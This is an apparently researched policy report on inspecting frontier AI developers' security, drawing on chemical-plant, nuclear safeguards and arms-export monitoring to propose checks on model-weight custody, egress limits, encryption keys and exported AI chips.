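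### Prescriptive and outcome standards

US companies that hold classified information work mostly under prescriptive rules. The government grades the information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do, and prescribes how to store each grade. A contractor must keep Secret documents in an approved safe, vault or secure room, for example. Under the rules for the most sensitive intelligence, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if staff leave material out in the room, and within 15 minutes if staff lock it in an approved container. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* borrows these response times.

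Such rules leave the inspector little discretion. If a safe is not an approved model, any inspector would record the same finding. The company also knows in advance what the inspector will look for. But if the company follows every rule, the inspector has no finding to record, even if a thief could get in by a method the rules don't mention. Fixed rules can also be hard on small companies. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that many firms with fewer than 50 employees see the rules on classified information as a significant barrier to federal contracts.

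The former US programme for chemical plants, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), used outcome standards. CISA's *Risk-Based Performance Standards (RBPS)* lists 18 standards, on matters such as the perimeter, theft of chemicals, cybersecurity and background checks. Congress barred CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), from rejecting a plant's security plan for including or lacking a particular measure. DHS could reject a plan only if its measures as a whole fell short of a standard.

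This gave inspectors much more to decide. DHS's *Summary of Public Comments Received on the Draft Risk Based Performance Standards* records companies asking what "sufficient delay" meant and how "vigorous" differed from "extremely vigorous". Others feared that inspectors would turn the guidance into an unofficial checklist. Six commenters thought one passage required armed guards. DHS replied that a plant could instead detect intruders early and delay them until the police arrived, or install controls that quickly made the chemicals harmless. An inspector might therefore have to judge whether three plants with entirely different defences were each secure enough.

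Some companies also complained that the numbers in the draft, such as response times and the share of vehicles to search, looked like requirements. DHS removed nearly all of these numbers, which preserved the plants' flexibility but could have helped two inspectors reach the same verdict had they stayed. Congress partly changed its approach in 2014. CISA's *Guidance for CFATS Regulations* describes a voluntary fast track that Congress created for lower-risk plants, with a list of specific measures that would satisfy the standards.

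A security plan can combine the advantages of both kinds of standard. The company chooses its measures, the authority decides whether they are sufficient, and the approved plan gives the inspector a list of specific promises to check at that site. Most of the judgement happens during the review, when there is time to argue. The plan would also help a US inspection law meet the *Burger* condition that the law limit inspectors' discretion.

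### One chemical plant, from declaration to inspection

Suppose a company made bleach and stored chlorine in steel cylinders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), it had to file an online declaration, called a Top-Screen, if it held more than a threshold quantity of any listed chemical. The counting method depended on the danger, and for theft the company counted only chemicals in transport packaging, such as the cylinders, presumably because a thief can't easily carry off a fixed tank. A company officer, or someone an officer designated, had to attest that the declaration was accurate.

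The programme therefore began with self-attestation. But if a plant didn't answer, DHS could presume it was high-risk, order it to file, and then fine it, inspect it or order it to stop operating.

DHS used the declaration to decide whether the plant was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. The company then wrote a vulnerability assessment. It might have found, for example, that someone could drive a truck through the back fence and load it with cylinders. Next, the company wrote a site security plan to deal with the weaknesses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it had to explain in the plan how its chosen measures met each applicable standard for the plant's tier and how they addressed possible attacks such as vehicle bombs and ground assaults. The plan could include measures the company had not yet installed, with completion dates.

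If the plan looked sufficient on paper, DHS issued a letter of authorization and sent inspectors. *What to Expect During a CFATS Inspection*, a 2019 briefing by McNeely and Frey, explains how the visit worked. An inspector arranged the date by phone or email and said which staff and documents should be available, including the chemical inventory, the site layout, and records of training and past security breaches. The team could review some matters beforehand, such as background checks and computer systems, by requesting documents or interviewing staff by phone. This left more time on site for things the inspectors had to see.

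The inspectors began the visit by explaining its purpose, then used four methods: observation, document review, testing and interviews. At the bleach plant, they might have looked at the alarm on the back fence, read its maintenance log, set it off, and asked a guard what he would do when it sounded. Each method could expose a different failure. For example, a test might show that the alarm worked, while an interview might show that the guard did not know whom to call.

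Before leaving, the team went through its findings with the staff, who could correct misunderstandings or produce a missing document. The company then had 30 days to revise its plan, after which DHS decided whether to issue a letter of approval. The deadlines for the unfinished measures ran from the issue of that letter. Inspectors had therefore visited the site before DHS gave its final approval, a step that an AI regulator would skip if it approved a developer's plan from the paperwork alone.

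During compliance inspections after the approval, inspectors checked that the company was still carrying out its plan, that it had finished new measures on time, and that earlier corrections had lasted. They asked for evidence of work in progress, such as quotations, budget approvals and installation records. If the company wanted to replace a fence camera with a different system, it had to show that the new one was equally good and submit a revised plan. If it was going to miss a deadline, it had to tell the inspection team, propose a new date and, where possible, put temporary protection in place. It also had to audit its own compliance every year.

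Tailored plans took a long time to review. The Congressional Research Service (2014) reported that by November 2013, more than six years after DHS issued the rules, it had authorized plans for only 883 of roughly 4,300 plants. The rest kept operating because they didn't need an approved plan to do business. A similar backlog would be much worse for AI developers if they needed an approved plan before they could release a model. But a regulator would have only a dozen or so large developers to review, so it could spend far more time on each.

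### RAND's SAFE-AI proposal

Nobody has yet built a comparable regime for AI, but Mitch and colleagues outlined one after studying seven US security programmes, including CFATS. They call it SAFE-AI, for Securing Advanced Frontier Environment. It would need an act of Congress, and an expanded version of the Commerce Department's AI standards centre would run it. They also sketch two voluntary schemes, one for suppliers to the federal government and one led by industry.

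A developer would start by registering its training runs through a secure portal, with an estimate of the computing operations used, the type of model and the source of the computing power. The number of operations would determine its tier:

| Tier | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10^26 operations | Security plan against state attackers, regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting |
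| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 | Security plan that meets the baseline rules, yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10^23 | Registration, baseline rules, self-certification |

Before writing the plan, developers in the top two tiers could also have to assess their vulnerabilities, including those in staffing and supply chains. The regulator would then review the plan and inspect the site, much as DHS did with the bleach plant.

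SAFE-AI combines both kinds of standard. Every developer would follow a prescriptive baseline, which could roughly match RAND's SL3. Developers with the most powerful models would also have to meet outcome standards between SL3 and SL4. One such standard in the report is to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, stealing or tampering with the weights. An inspector can't check this directly, just as they can't directly check a RAND security level, so the developer's plan would have to break it down into specific measures, as with chemical plants.

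The regulator would check those measures through remote and in-person audits. Its staff would visit sites to examine the infrastructure and access controls, and interview security staff, developers and executives. They would also walk through working processes, such as a training pipeline or the response to an incident, and compare what people do with the plan. The interviews and walk-throughs seem especially useful at an AI company, where much of the work happens in software. For example, an engineer demonstrating how she debugs a model may reveal that she copies weights to her own machine every week, even though the plan rules this out.

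Reports would keep the regulator informed between visits. A developer would have to report a serious incident, such as unauthorized access or data theft, within 72 hours of discovering it. This would close the gap in the Illinois and California laws, which cover stolen weights only if someone is killed or injured. Every quarter, the developer would also report lesser events, such as attempted intrusions, and how long it took to detect and respond to them. It would also submit the results of regular network scans. An inspector could use these figures to decide where to look, but the developer produces them itself. A company that detects few intrusions may have good defences or poor detection, and an inspector couldn't tell which from the report alone.

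### Training compute as a basis for tiers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned, gives three reasons why training compute is a convenient measure. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. A regulator can therefore use it to place a developer in a tier before there are any weights to protect.

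Training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model answers. The last needs no further training, so an operator can make a model more capable without changing its tier. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the regulator counted only the latest training run, a powerful fine-tuned model could end up in the lowest tier.

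A developer distils a model by training a smaller one on the outputs of a larger one, which can preserve much of the capability with a fraction of the compute. The smaller file is also quicker to copy out of a data centre. A regime based on training compute might therefore apply weaker custody rules to the smaller model, even though it is easier to steal.

RAND's thresholds are only illustrative, and some look odd compared with existing law. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk but would fall in SAFE-AI's middle tier. Tier 3 also has no lower limit so, read literally, it would require a student to register a small model trained on a single computer.

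CFATS offers a better way to use a simple number. The quantity of chlorine at the bleach plant decided only whether it had to file a declaration, and DHS chose the tier after looking at other information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommends that regulators use training compute, if they use it at all, as an initial filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. For weights, the regulator could use compute to decide who must register, then set the tier according to what evaluations show the model can do. It would have to review the tier when the developer fine-tunes or distils the model. This approach would cause more arguments, because evaluation results are easier to dispute than a count of operations and the developer often runs the tests, but it would match the level of security to the harm a thief could do.

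### The draft SL5 standard

SAFE-AI relies on unfinished technical standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that federal agencies and many companies use. NIST is adapting it for AI, but companies will not have to use the AI version. In early 2026, NIST was still collecting comments on an outline of one part.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes further, but it is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, wrote it with help from security staff at AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips, so a site could meet the whole standard and still lack many ordinary protections.

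The draft is an overlay on the NIST catalogue, so it keeps NIST's controls and adds details to them. Many NIST controls have blanks for the user to fill in. For example, one control requires vestibules with two sets of interlocking doors at "organization-defined locations". The overlay specifies every entrance and exit of a "Red Zone", an area where staff may store or process protected information. An inspector can then check each one for a vestibule.

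The draft also calls for a physical limit on the data leaving the systems that hold the weights, but it gives no figure because the right one depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. It lets each company decide which operations need two people's approval. An inspector would have to get these details from the company's security plan, after someone had judged whether the company's choices were sensible.

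Many building requirements are easy to see on a visit. A Red Zone must be fully enclosed, with sensors on every entrance and no windows except where safety codes require them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. At least two authorized people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. The racks that process the weights must have shielding against electromagnetic leaks. An inspector can see the shielding, but only a specialist with instruments can test whether it blocks the signals.

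The requirements for chips are harder to check. The draft would require each AI chip to keep its memory inaccessible to its host computer, run only approved code, and prove to a remote party which software it started with. It also suggests testing a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. In March 2026, the Task Force judged that commercial chips still fell short. It noted that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depended on the host's processor for some of this protection, and that manufacturers' security promises excluded physical attacks. A strict inspector would therefore have recorded a finding at any site that relied on those chips alone, however well the company ran it.

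The draft sets five sensitivity levels for staff. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government security clearances, and people at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. An inspector can check the dates and read a sample of files. But the Task Force doubts that private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without the government's help.

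The draft also makes the company's own security chief or site manager responsible for certifying the facility, so a site at the highest security level would rely on self-attestation. The Task Force's open questions include how much assurance self-attestation gives compared with government accreditation.

### Checking five controls

The table applies the chemical inspectors' methods to five controls that might appear in a developer's security plan. The details are invented, except for the alarm response time, which comes from the SL5 draft. Each test checks one control with the developer's cooperation, unlike a simulated attack, in which testers look for any way in. The tests use dummy files and harmless programs because an inspection should not put the real weights at risk.

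| Control | Document | Observation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve any transfer of weights | Approval records for a sample of past transfers | Two employees approve a routine transfer, each from their own account | One employee tries to move a dummy file alone, and the system refuses |
| Egress limit of 1 megabyte per second | Diagram of every connection out of the weight systems, with its cap | The limiting device is in place, and the cables match the diagram | A harmless 1-gigabyte file takes about 17 minutes to leave |
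| Chips that hold weights run only approved code | List of approved programs, with the tests that each one passed | A chip's signed report of its software matches the list | The chip rejects a harmless program that nobody has approved |
| Only vetted staff enter the server room alone | Staff list with access rights and screening dates | The people in the room match the list, and visitors have escorts | A former employee's badge and password no longer work |
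| Guards reach the server room within 5 minutes of an alarm | Alarm log and maintenance records | Sensors cover every entrance | The inspector sets off a sensor and times the guards |

The inspector should choose the samples, because a company that picks the past transfers can pick ones with complete records. For the first control, two-person approval, the inspector also needs to know who can change the rule. The control offers little protection if a single administrator can switch it off, or if one employee knows a colleague's password.

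With egress limited to 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a 2-terabyte model. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection without a cap, the same copy would take less than half an hour. But the timed file tests only one connection. A second cable that isn't on the diagram would let a thief bypass the limit, so tracing the cables may matter more than the test. The inspector should also ask about smaller models on the same systems, because even with the limit, a thief could copy a distilled 100-gigabyte model in little more than a day.

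Checking the code on the chips needs more technical help than the other checks. The inspector needs a way to match the chip's identity to its physical location, to be sure that the signed report comes from the chip in the rack and not from another machine. The check also depends on how well the company reviewed the programs on the approved list. An approved program with a flaw could still copy the weights without failing any check in the table.

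An inspector could examine the chip's report and most of the documents remotely, but would have to visit to check the cables, the people in the room and the guards' response. The guards shouldn't know when the alarm will be tested, but someone in charge must, so that nobody mistakes the inspector for an intruder. A fast response on a weekday afternoon doesn't show that the night shift would be as quick, so the inspector should compare the result with the response times in the alarm log.

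## Keeping account of model weights

An inspector who finds every lock and alarm in order still doesn't know whether someone took a copy of the weights last month. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with plutonium. Their main method is material accountancy, which means comparing measured stock with recorded stock and flows to check whether any is missing.

### The nuclear balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear material in most countries under agreements based on a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. The purpose of these inspections, known as safeguards, is to detect a state that diverts material to weapons. The operator of a plant measures its material, keeps books and reports through its government. IAEA inspectors then make independent measurements to check the figures, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. For each area of the plant and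 each accounting period, they work out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should hold 550 kg. If inspectors measure 548 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Imprecise instruments or material stuck in pipes and filters could explain the difference, so it doesn't prove theft. The difference can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. The IAEA therefore states the amount with its margin of error. It doesn't have to establish who took any missing material or whether they wanted it for a bomb.

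The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge whether a discrepancy matters. This is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg.

At a large plant, small measurement errors can hide large losses. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the overall measurement error is 1%, the standard error of the balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm would have to set the alarm at about 132 kg (1.645 standard errors, if the errors follow a normal distribution). A theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. About 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs, would have to be missing for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss.

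The IAEA therefore adds seals and cameras. A seal is a tag or wire that nobody can remove without leaving a trace. If inspectors measure a container, seal it and find the seal intact a year later, they can rely on the old measurement. A camera above a storage pool records any container that leaves. Neither device measures plutonium, but a thief taking 8 kg would still have to get it past them, even if measurement error would hide the loss. These additions can also distract from accountancy. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* criticised the IAEA for putting a broader mix of safeguards ahead of better basic accountancy at declared plants.

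### Why the balance fails for weights

An inspector can count files of model weights without any measurement error and still miss the theft of an entire model, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place. Suppose a developer begins the month with four copies of a model, makes and deletes none, and ends the month with four. An inspector would find nothing missing even if a thief had copied one of them over the network in the meantime. Nuclear accountancy works because plutonium that a thief takes is no longer in the store.

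The balance is still of some use for weights. It would reveal a stolen drive, or a fifth copy that a researcher had made on another server. But the inspector can find an extra copy only on systems open to inspection, and a thief will keep the stolen copy somewhere else.

Seals and cameras are also less useful. An intact seal on a server shows that nobody removed the drives, but anyone with access over the network could have copied their contents. A camera may show an employee at her desk without showing what she is sending.

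Both work better for weights on disconnected media. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would keep the most sensitive weights in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, each inside a single facility. Transfers between enclaves that exceed the outbound limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The company could number, seal and sign for each drive, much as a nuclear operator does with a container of plutonium.

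### What an inspector can count instead

Inspectors can't count stolen copies of the weights, so they have to check what someone would need to make and use one. A developer can keep records of its authorised copies, its encryption keys, access to the weights, the machines allowed to decrypt them, and the data leaving the system. Any of these records can be false, so inspectors need to check each one against evidence that the person who keeps it doesn't control.

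A copy register lists each authorised copy's location, approver and hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so an inspector can confirm a file matches the register without reading the weights. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may make copies that nobody tracks centrally, provided the company either blocks copies that break its storage rules or regularly searches for them. RAND's SL3 measures are much easier to inspect because the company keeps the weights in a small number of central locations, only 20 people can make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

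The register will be incomplete if someone hides a copy, or if a backup system makes one automatically and nobody lists it. Searching the company's storage for files that match the registered hashes will find exact duplicates, but changing a single number in a file or encrypting it changes its hash. The inspector should also look for very large files that the company can't explain, and compare the total storage in use with the total in the register. An invoice from a backup provider may reveal storage that the company forgot to mention.

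Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key, so who holds the keys matters at least as much as who holds the files. A list of keyholders can omit people with emergency access. RAND heard from experts that, even in well-protected systems, some operations or legal staff may be able to reach all the relevant keys for administrative or compliance reasons. An inspector can query the key management system directly for the accounts that can release a key, and compare them with the company's list. The inspector can also ask staff to recover a test key that the company says is unrecoverable. If they succeed, there is a means of access that the list doesn't show. At SL5, RAND would allow no such recovery, so a company that lost its key would also lose the data.

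Someone may also have copied a key before the inspection. The company can replace the key while the inspector watches, but the new key protects only files encrypted with it. A thief who has the old file and key can still open the model.

An access log shows which account used the weights and when, but not who was at the keyboard, and an administrator may be able to delete entries. For SL2, RAND recommends a log that staff can add to but not edit. For SL4, it recommends protecting the log with hardware, such as a one-way link that sends entries to a separate network. If another party holds a second copy of the log, comparing the two will expose later deletions. Badge records also help, because an account active in the server room while its owner was abroad needs an explanation. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to use, so that any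 access raises an alarm, though many of its experts doubted that such traps work.

A thief could reach the weights through a machine that is allowed to decrypt them. The company should list these machines, and its key management system should release keys only to them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would have each AI chip store its keys in a secure component that the host computer can't read. The chip would also sign a report on its software with an identity key from the factory (remote attestation). An inspector can compare these signed reports with the log of released keys and with the chips in the racks. If a key went to a machine that isn't in any rack, the list is false or incomplete.

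Even a genuine machine running approved software can leak weights. The draft warns of "composition attacks", in which someone combines several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. These attacks are hard to prevent. In RAND's example, a program that reads one weight at a time looks harmless, but an engineer can run it until it has read them all. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives its users full access to the weights anyway. So the inspector needs a list of the approved programs and evidence that someone outside the team has tested what they can do in combination.

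Data leaving the system is the last thing to count and perhaps the most useful, because anyone who steals the weights over a network has to send them out. A traffic record can be wrong because the meter missed a connection or because someone carried out a drive. Inspectors can check the meter against the network carrier's own figures, and they can check for removed drives using records of searches at the door. A thief may also hide weights inside ordinary-looking output, which monitoring software may miss, but the hidden data still counts towards a limit on total volume.

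### How long copying takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. The same copy would take 100 days under an egress limit, a cap on outgoing data, of 10 gigabytes (GB) a day.

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight takes only 4 bits (half a byte). Many models also consist partly of separate "experts", so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows how much difference this makes. The last two columns apply limits that RAND proposed for SL5 and SL4.

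| What the thief takes | Size | 1 gigabit per second | 10 GB a day | 50 GB a month (SL5) | 5% of the full model a year (SL4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at one byte each | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 100 days | 20 months | 20 years |
| All weights at 4 bits each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 50 days | 10 months | 10 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12.5 days | 2.5 months | 2.5 years |

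RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file. On that assumption, a thief would need only ten days to steal that part under the 10 GB limit.

The SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit in this example, but it covers only information leaving a completely isolated network, where several people must review and approve each extraction. The SL4 limit covers all network connections, which operate continuously and which RAND would restrict in hardware. The SL5 limit is also fixed at 50 GB a month, while the SL4 limit grows with the model, and the two would be equal for a model of 12 TB. For a smaller model, an inspector at an SL5 site shouldn't treat 50 GB a month as safe in itself, because much of the protection comes from the reviews.

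RAND's example for researchers at SL3 has a similar problem. RAND suggests limiting the output of flexible research tools to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 10 GB for this model. But it also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month, and with perhaps 50 accounts that adds up to 600 GB a year. An attacker who controlled all the accounts could take the 4-bit version in ten months. The inspector should therefore add up the individual allowances and compare the total with the size of the smallest useful copy.

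RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. Both sides may be right about different settings. Researchers in an isolated room can often do without large outputs, but a public service must send out its answers. If a token takes about four bytes, a yearly limit of 5% of a 1 TB model allows only about 34 million tokens a day, which a single busy server could probably produce in a few hours. The company could divide its service among many servers with separate limits, but then an attacker could take a different part of the model from each one.

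The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mostly avoids this conflict because it covers models that a developer uses internally, for example to automate its own research. It suggests saving bandwidth by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or by sending out only summaries of results. Both steps could inconvenience researchers, and the draft acknowledges that the bandwidth limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need.

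An egress limit only slows theft. If nobody checks the traffic for four months, a thief can spend 100 days copying a model without being noticed. For a similar reason, the IAEA bases its detection times on how long a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into a weapon.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, says the company uses more than 100 security controls. They include two-person authorization for access to weights, and software that lets employees' computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also reported "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold the weights. In the accompanying report, Anthropic said that its first implementation of the new standard would almost certainly be imperfect and that the company expected to improve it.

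These commitments are useful, but an inspector would still have to establish most of the details. A preliminary limit might be low enough to delay a thief for months, or it might only stop the fastest copying. The inspector would need the figure, the size of the smallest model it protects, and a list of exempt connections. The inspector would also need to know whether two-person authorization covers every route to the weights or only the usual one.

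The evidence that developers use hardware-protected decryption is weaker. This relies on confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but the technology for AI chips wasn't yet ready for commercial use. For weights, RAND wanted the decryption key to be created inside the protected area and never to leave it. The code there would run the model and output only the model's answers.

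In 2026, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* found that commercial chips still lacked protection against composition attacks and mentioned two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a research design that doesn't rely on the computer's main processor and has the chip verify the sequence of tasks. The other is to allow only large, combined programs that someone has checked for leaks, both alone and together. Companies could adopt the second remedy without waiting for a chip maker, but it would make their software harder to write. This draft standard describes a future goal, so the fact that developers' security staff helped write it isn't evidence that the developers already meet it.

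### Copies at cloud companies

A developer that serves its models through other companies' clouds needs a register that covers those sites too. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* includes an entry for the "shipper/receiver difference", the gap between what one plant reports sending and what the next reports receiving. An inspector could check weights in a similar way if the developer and the cloud company each recorded every transfer, by comparing the two records. The hashes should match exactly, so measurement error could not explain a mismatch. A transfer that appears in only one record would be a finding, even if nobody yet knew who was responsible.

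This comparison wouldn't detect copying by an employee of the cloud company after the weights arrive. Encryption reduces the risk if the developer keeps the keys and releases them only to approved machines. But the cloud company's technicians still have physical access to those machines, and, as noted earlier, chip manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks.

RAND considered ordinary cloud hosting insufficient for higher levels of security. At SL3, it called for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, on machines that the developer doesn't share with other customers. At SL4, the developer's hardware would need at least a separate room. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't offer this, though a more specialised service might.

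The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the corporate spies against whom Anthropic promised protection must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds host its models. A reasonable reply is that data centre staff may be able to reach the machines without having authorised access to the weights, and Anthropic's controls may be good enough to stop them from getting the weights. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force also required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment.

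The dispute is hard to settle from outside because it depends on details at the cloud partner's site. An inspector would have to see which of the partner's employees can open the racks, read the machines' memory or change their software. If the approval gives the inspector access only to the developer, the inspector will have to rely on what the partner has told the developer.

### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

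Developers constantly make new versions of their models. They save intermediate versions during training, fine-tune models for particular tasks, and compress them to run more cheaply. Each version has a different hash, so a register that lists only the approved model would omit most of the files worth stealing.

The register should record which model each version came from, what the developer changed and whether it deleted the earlier file. Each new version should keep the original's protection until an evaluation shows that the new version can do less harm. A 4-bit copy would stay under full protection, because it keeps most of the original's abilities in half the space. Researchers could still follow a simpler procedure for small experimental models.

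An inspector can check the register against the records of the computers that did the work. Fine-tuning and compression leave traces in job schedules and storage logs. If a compression job ran for six hours in March but the register lists no compressed model from that month, the inspector should ask where the result went. If the company deleted it, the storage system should have a record of the deletion.

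Some fine-tuned versions consist of the original model and a small file of changes. The file is of little use to a thief if the original is secret. But when a company adds a dangerous capability to a public model, a thief needs to steal only the file. A limit of 10 GB a day on outgoing data would let a 1 GB file through in less than two and a half hours. RAND acknowledged that limits on output may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous. Security would then depend almost entirely on controlling keys and access.

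An outsider can distil a model by training a new one on its answers, without touching the original file. No register covers the new model, even if the developer's records of copies, keys and machines are all correct. RAND recommends watching for unusual patterns of questions that suggest such an attempt. An inspector can check whether the developer does this, but such monitoring covers how people use the service rather than custody of the weights.

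### When publication ends custody

Custody ends when a developer publishes a model's complete weights, so the authority should close that model's entry in the register that day. It should keep the entries for unpublished versions open, because those versions may be more capable or have fewer safeguards. Any keys or servers the developer also used for other models still need protection.

A developer that shares weights with selected outsiders still expects the weights to stay secret. Both leaks that RAND counted involved copies held by outsiders. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. The leaked file was a compressed version, so a search for the original's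 hash would not have found it.

After a leak, the authority should still require the company to keep its logs and keys until investigators know how the leak happened, since the same weakness may expose the next model. If only an encrypted copy has leaked, custody continues, and the company should protect the key because it is the only thing keeping the model secret.

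## Keeping account of high-end chips

Material accountancy suits chips much better than model weights, because a stolen chip will be missing from the next count. Each chip also has a serial number, which an inspector can check against the exporter's list of chips sold to that data centre. But chips are harder to count when they are abroad, and a count doesn't show who is renting them.

### Inventories of exported weapons

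Since 1996, US law has required the government to monitor how foreign buyers use and store American weapons. According to Federal Times' *Unknowns about Ukraine gear accountability revealed in watchdog report* (2024), routine monitoring consists of regular visits to the buyer's installations. Enhanced monitoring, for sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and night-vision equipment, adds an inventory of every serial number.

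In Ukraine, staff of the Defense Department (DoD) were supposed to make the first inventory of a weapon within 90 days of its arrival, but they fell far behind after the Russian invasion of 2022. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that on 2 June 2023 inventories were late for $1.005 billion, or 59%, of the $1.699 billion in weapons under enhanced monitoring. The department's database of these weapons was also inaccurate.

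Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's aid to Ukraine poorly tracked and monitored despite improvements* quotes the concern that inventory delays "may increase the risk of theft or diversion". A late inventory doesn't mean that a weapon is missing, though, and Task & Purpose noted that the inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons.

As one way to catch up, DoD Office of Inspector General's *Sufficiency of Staffing at Logistics Hubs in Poland* (2023) called for methods to record every weapon's serial number in Poland before the transfer to Ukraine. By December 2024, DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reported "significant improvements". But the department was having similar trouble in Israel. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*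 (2025) says that in November 2024 the department had records for only 44% of the items there under enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war in Gaza.

Chips should be easier to count than missiles, because they stay in the same racks for years and aren't used up. The manufacturer can also record each serial number at the factory, which serves the same purpose as the count in Poland. But in both countries the inventories fell behind when deliveries surged and staffing didn't keep up, and the same could happen with AI chips, whose exports have grown very quickly.

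### Commerce Department end-use checks

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of AI chips and runs end-use checks. It may check before granting a licence that the buyer is genuine and has a plausible use for the goods, or check after delivery that the goods arrived and are still there. BIS export control officers at US embassies and consulates do many of these checks, and visiting agents and other embassy staff do the rest.

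In the early 2020s, BIS completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad. One, in Singapore, covered most of Southeast Asia, which has since become a major market for AI chips.

These officers have no right to enter a foreign company's building, so they depend on the host government and the company to let them in. China allows visits under a 2004 understanding, and its commerce ministry arranges them. Under a BIS policy in place since October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS begins adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exporting to that company harder. After another 60 days, BIS begins moving the company to the Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive US goods. The threat of listing gives governments a reason to cooperate.

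BIS's published totals don't separate AI chips from other goods, so little is public about what the checks have found on them. The best-documented smuggling cases come from prosecutors. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged people linked to the server maker Super Micro, but not the company itself, with conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. According to the indictment, they set up dummy servers for auditors to see after the real ones had gone. If so, anyone who counted only boxes or labels would have found nothing missing. Inspectors should therefore request a signed identity report from each chip. They can help confirm that the report came from a particular server by switching that server off and seeing whether the responses stop.

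The number of chips to check could rise sharply. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 show that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the buyer must vet its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely. BIS would need China's cooperation to check on site whether a buyer had done so.

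### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't have to look at every chip to notice a large loss. Suppose there are N chips on the list and d of them are missing. To have a probability p of finding at least one gap, the inspector must check a random sample of about n chips, where:

n = (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/d))

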